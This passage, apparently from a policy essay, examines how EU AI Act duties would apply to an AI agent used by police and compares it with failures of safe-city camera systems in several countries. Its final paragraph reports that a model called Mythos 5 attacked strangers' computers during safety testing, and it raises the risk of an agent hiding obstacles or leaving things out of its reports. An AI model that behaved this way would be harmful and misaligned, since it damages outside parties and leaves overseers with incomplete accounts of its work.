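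Suppliers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life after it is sold, but this duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement. The cases a supplier most needs to see, such as the man with the umbrella, may therefore be excluded. The duty to report serious incidents partly helps, because it can cover breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights as well as injuries.

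Software that writes police reports from video may fall outside the high-risk rules altogether. The list of high-risk police uses includes software that assesses the reliability of evidence, but doesn't mention report writing. An authority could still treat the whole agent as one high-risk system, and that seems the better reading when one product handles monitoring, report writing and dispatch. A supplier that sold the report writer separately would have a stronger case for exemption.

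None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for systems of this kind, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. The Act as first adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use into compliance. A force that buys the agent early in 2027 could therefore run it for years before most of the duties in the table apply to it, which would repeat the order of events in Kenya.

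Since August 2025, EU rules have required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The rules cover the model inside the agent if its maker offers it on the EU market, wherever the maker is based. They don't govern how a police force uses the model. The duties in the table would not apply if the same force were in Nairobi.

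### Were the failures only political?

A sceptic could object that these failures were political. Governments kept contracts secret, the Ugandan police searched for protesters, and the Buenos Aires legislature never set up the committee that the city's law required. On this view, the cameras hardly mattered, and anyone who wants to learn about AI should study it directly.

Recognition errors played little part in the worst cases, which had mostly political causes. Those causes are the most likely to persist when the software changes, because the same ministries will buy the newer systems, often from the same suppliers and under the same secrecy laws.

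Some of the failures weren't political. Someone put Ibarrola's number in another man's warrant by mistake. Cameras in Lahore stayed broken because they weren't maintained, and police in Mauritius used cameras that nobody had tested. Mistakes like these also happen in well-governed countries, and people have more chances to make them with a more complicated product.

Identifying protesters in Serbia in 2021 took many officers, and the public learned about it partly because some of them testified in court. An AI agent could do the same work with the help of a few officers, which would leave fewer witnesses for a court to question.

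The objection holds for failures that begin inside a model. No camera network in the earlier cases hid an obstacle from its operator or attacked a stranger's computer. Mythos 5 did attack strangers' computers, in a country with independent courts, during tests by an institute whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour. Safe-city cases can't show how common such conduct is or how to prevent it. A city could meet every condition in the Buenos Aires rulings, including the register, committee and impact assessment, and still not know whether its AI agent left things out of its reports.
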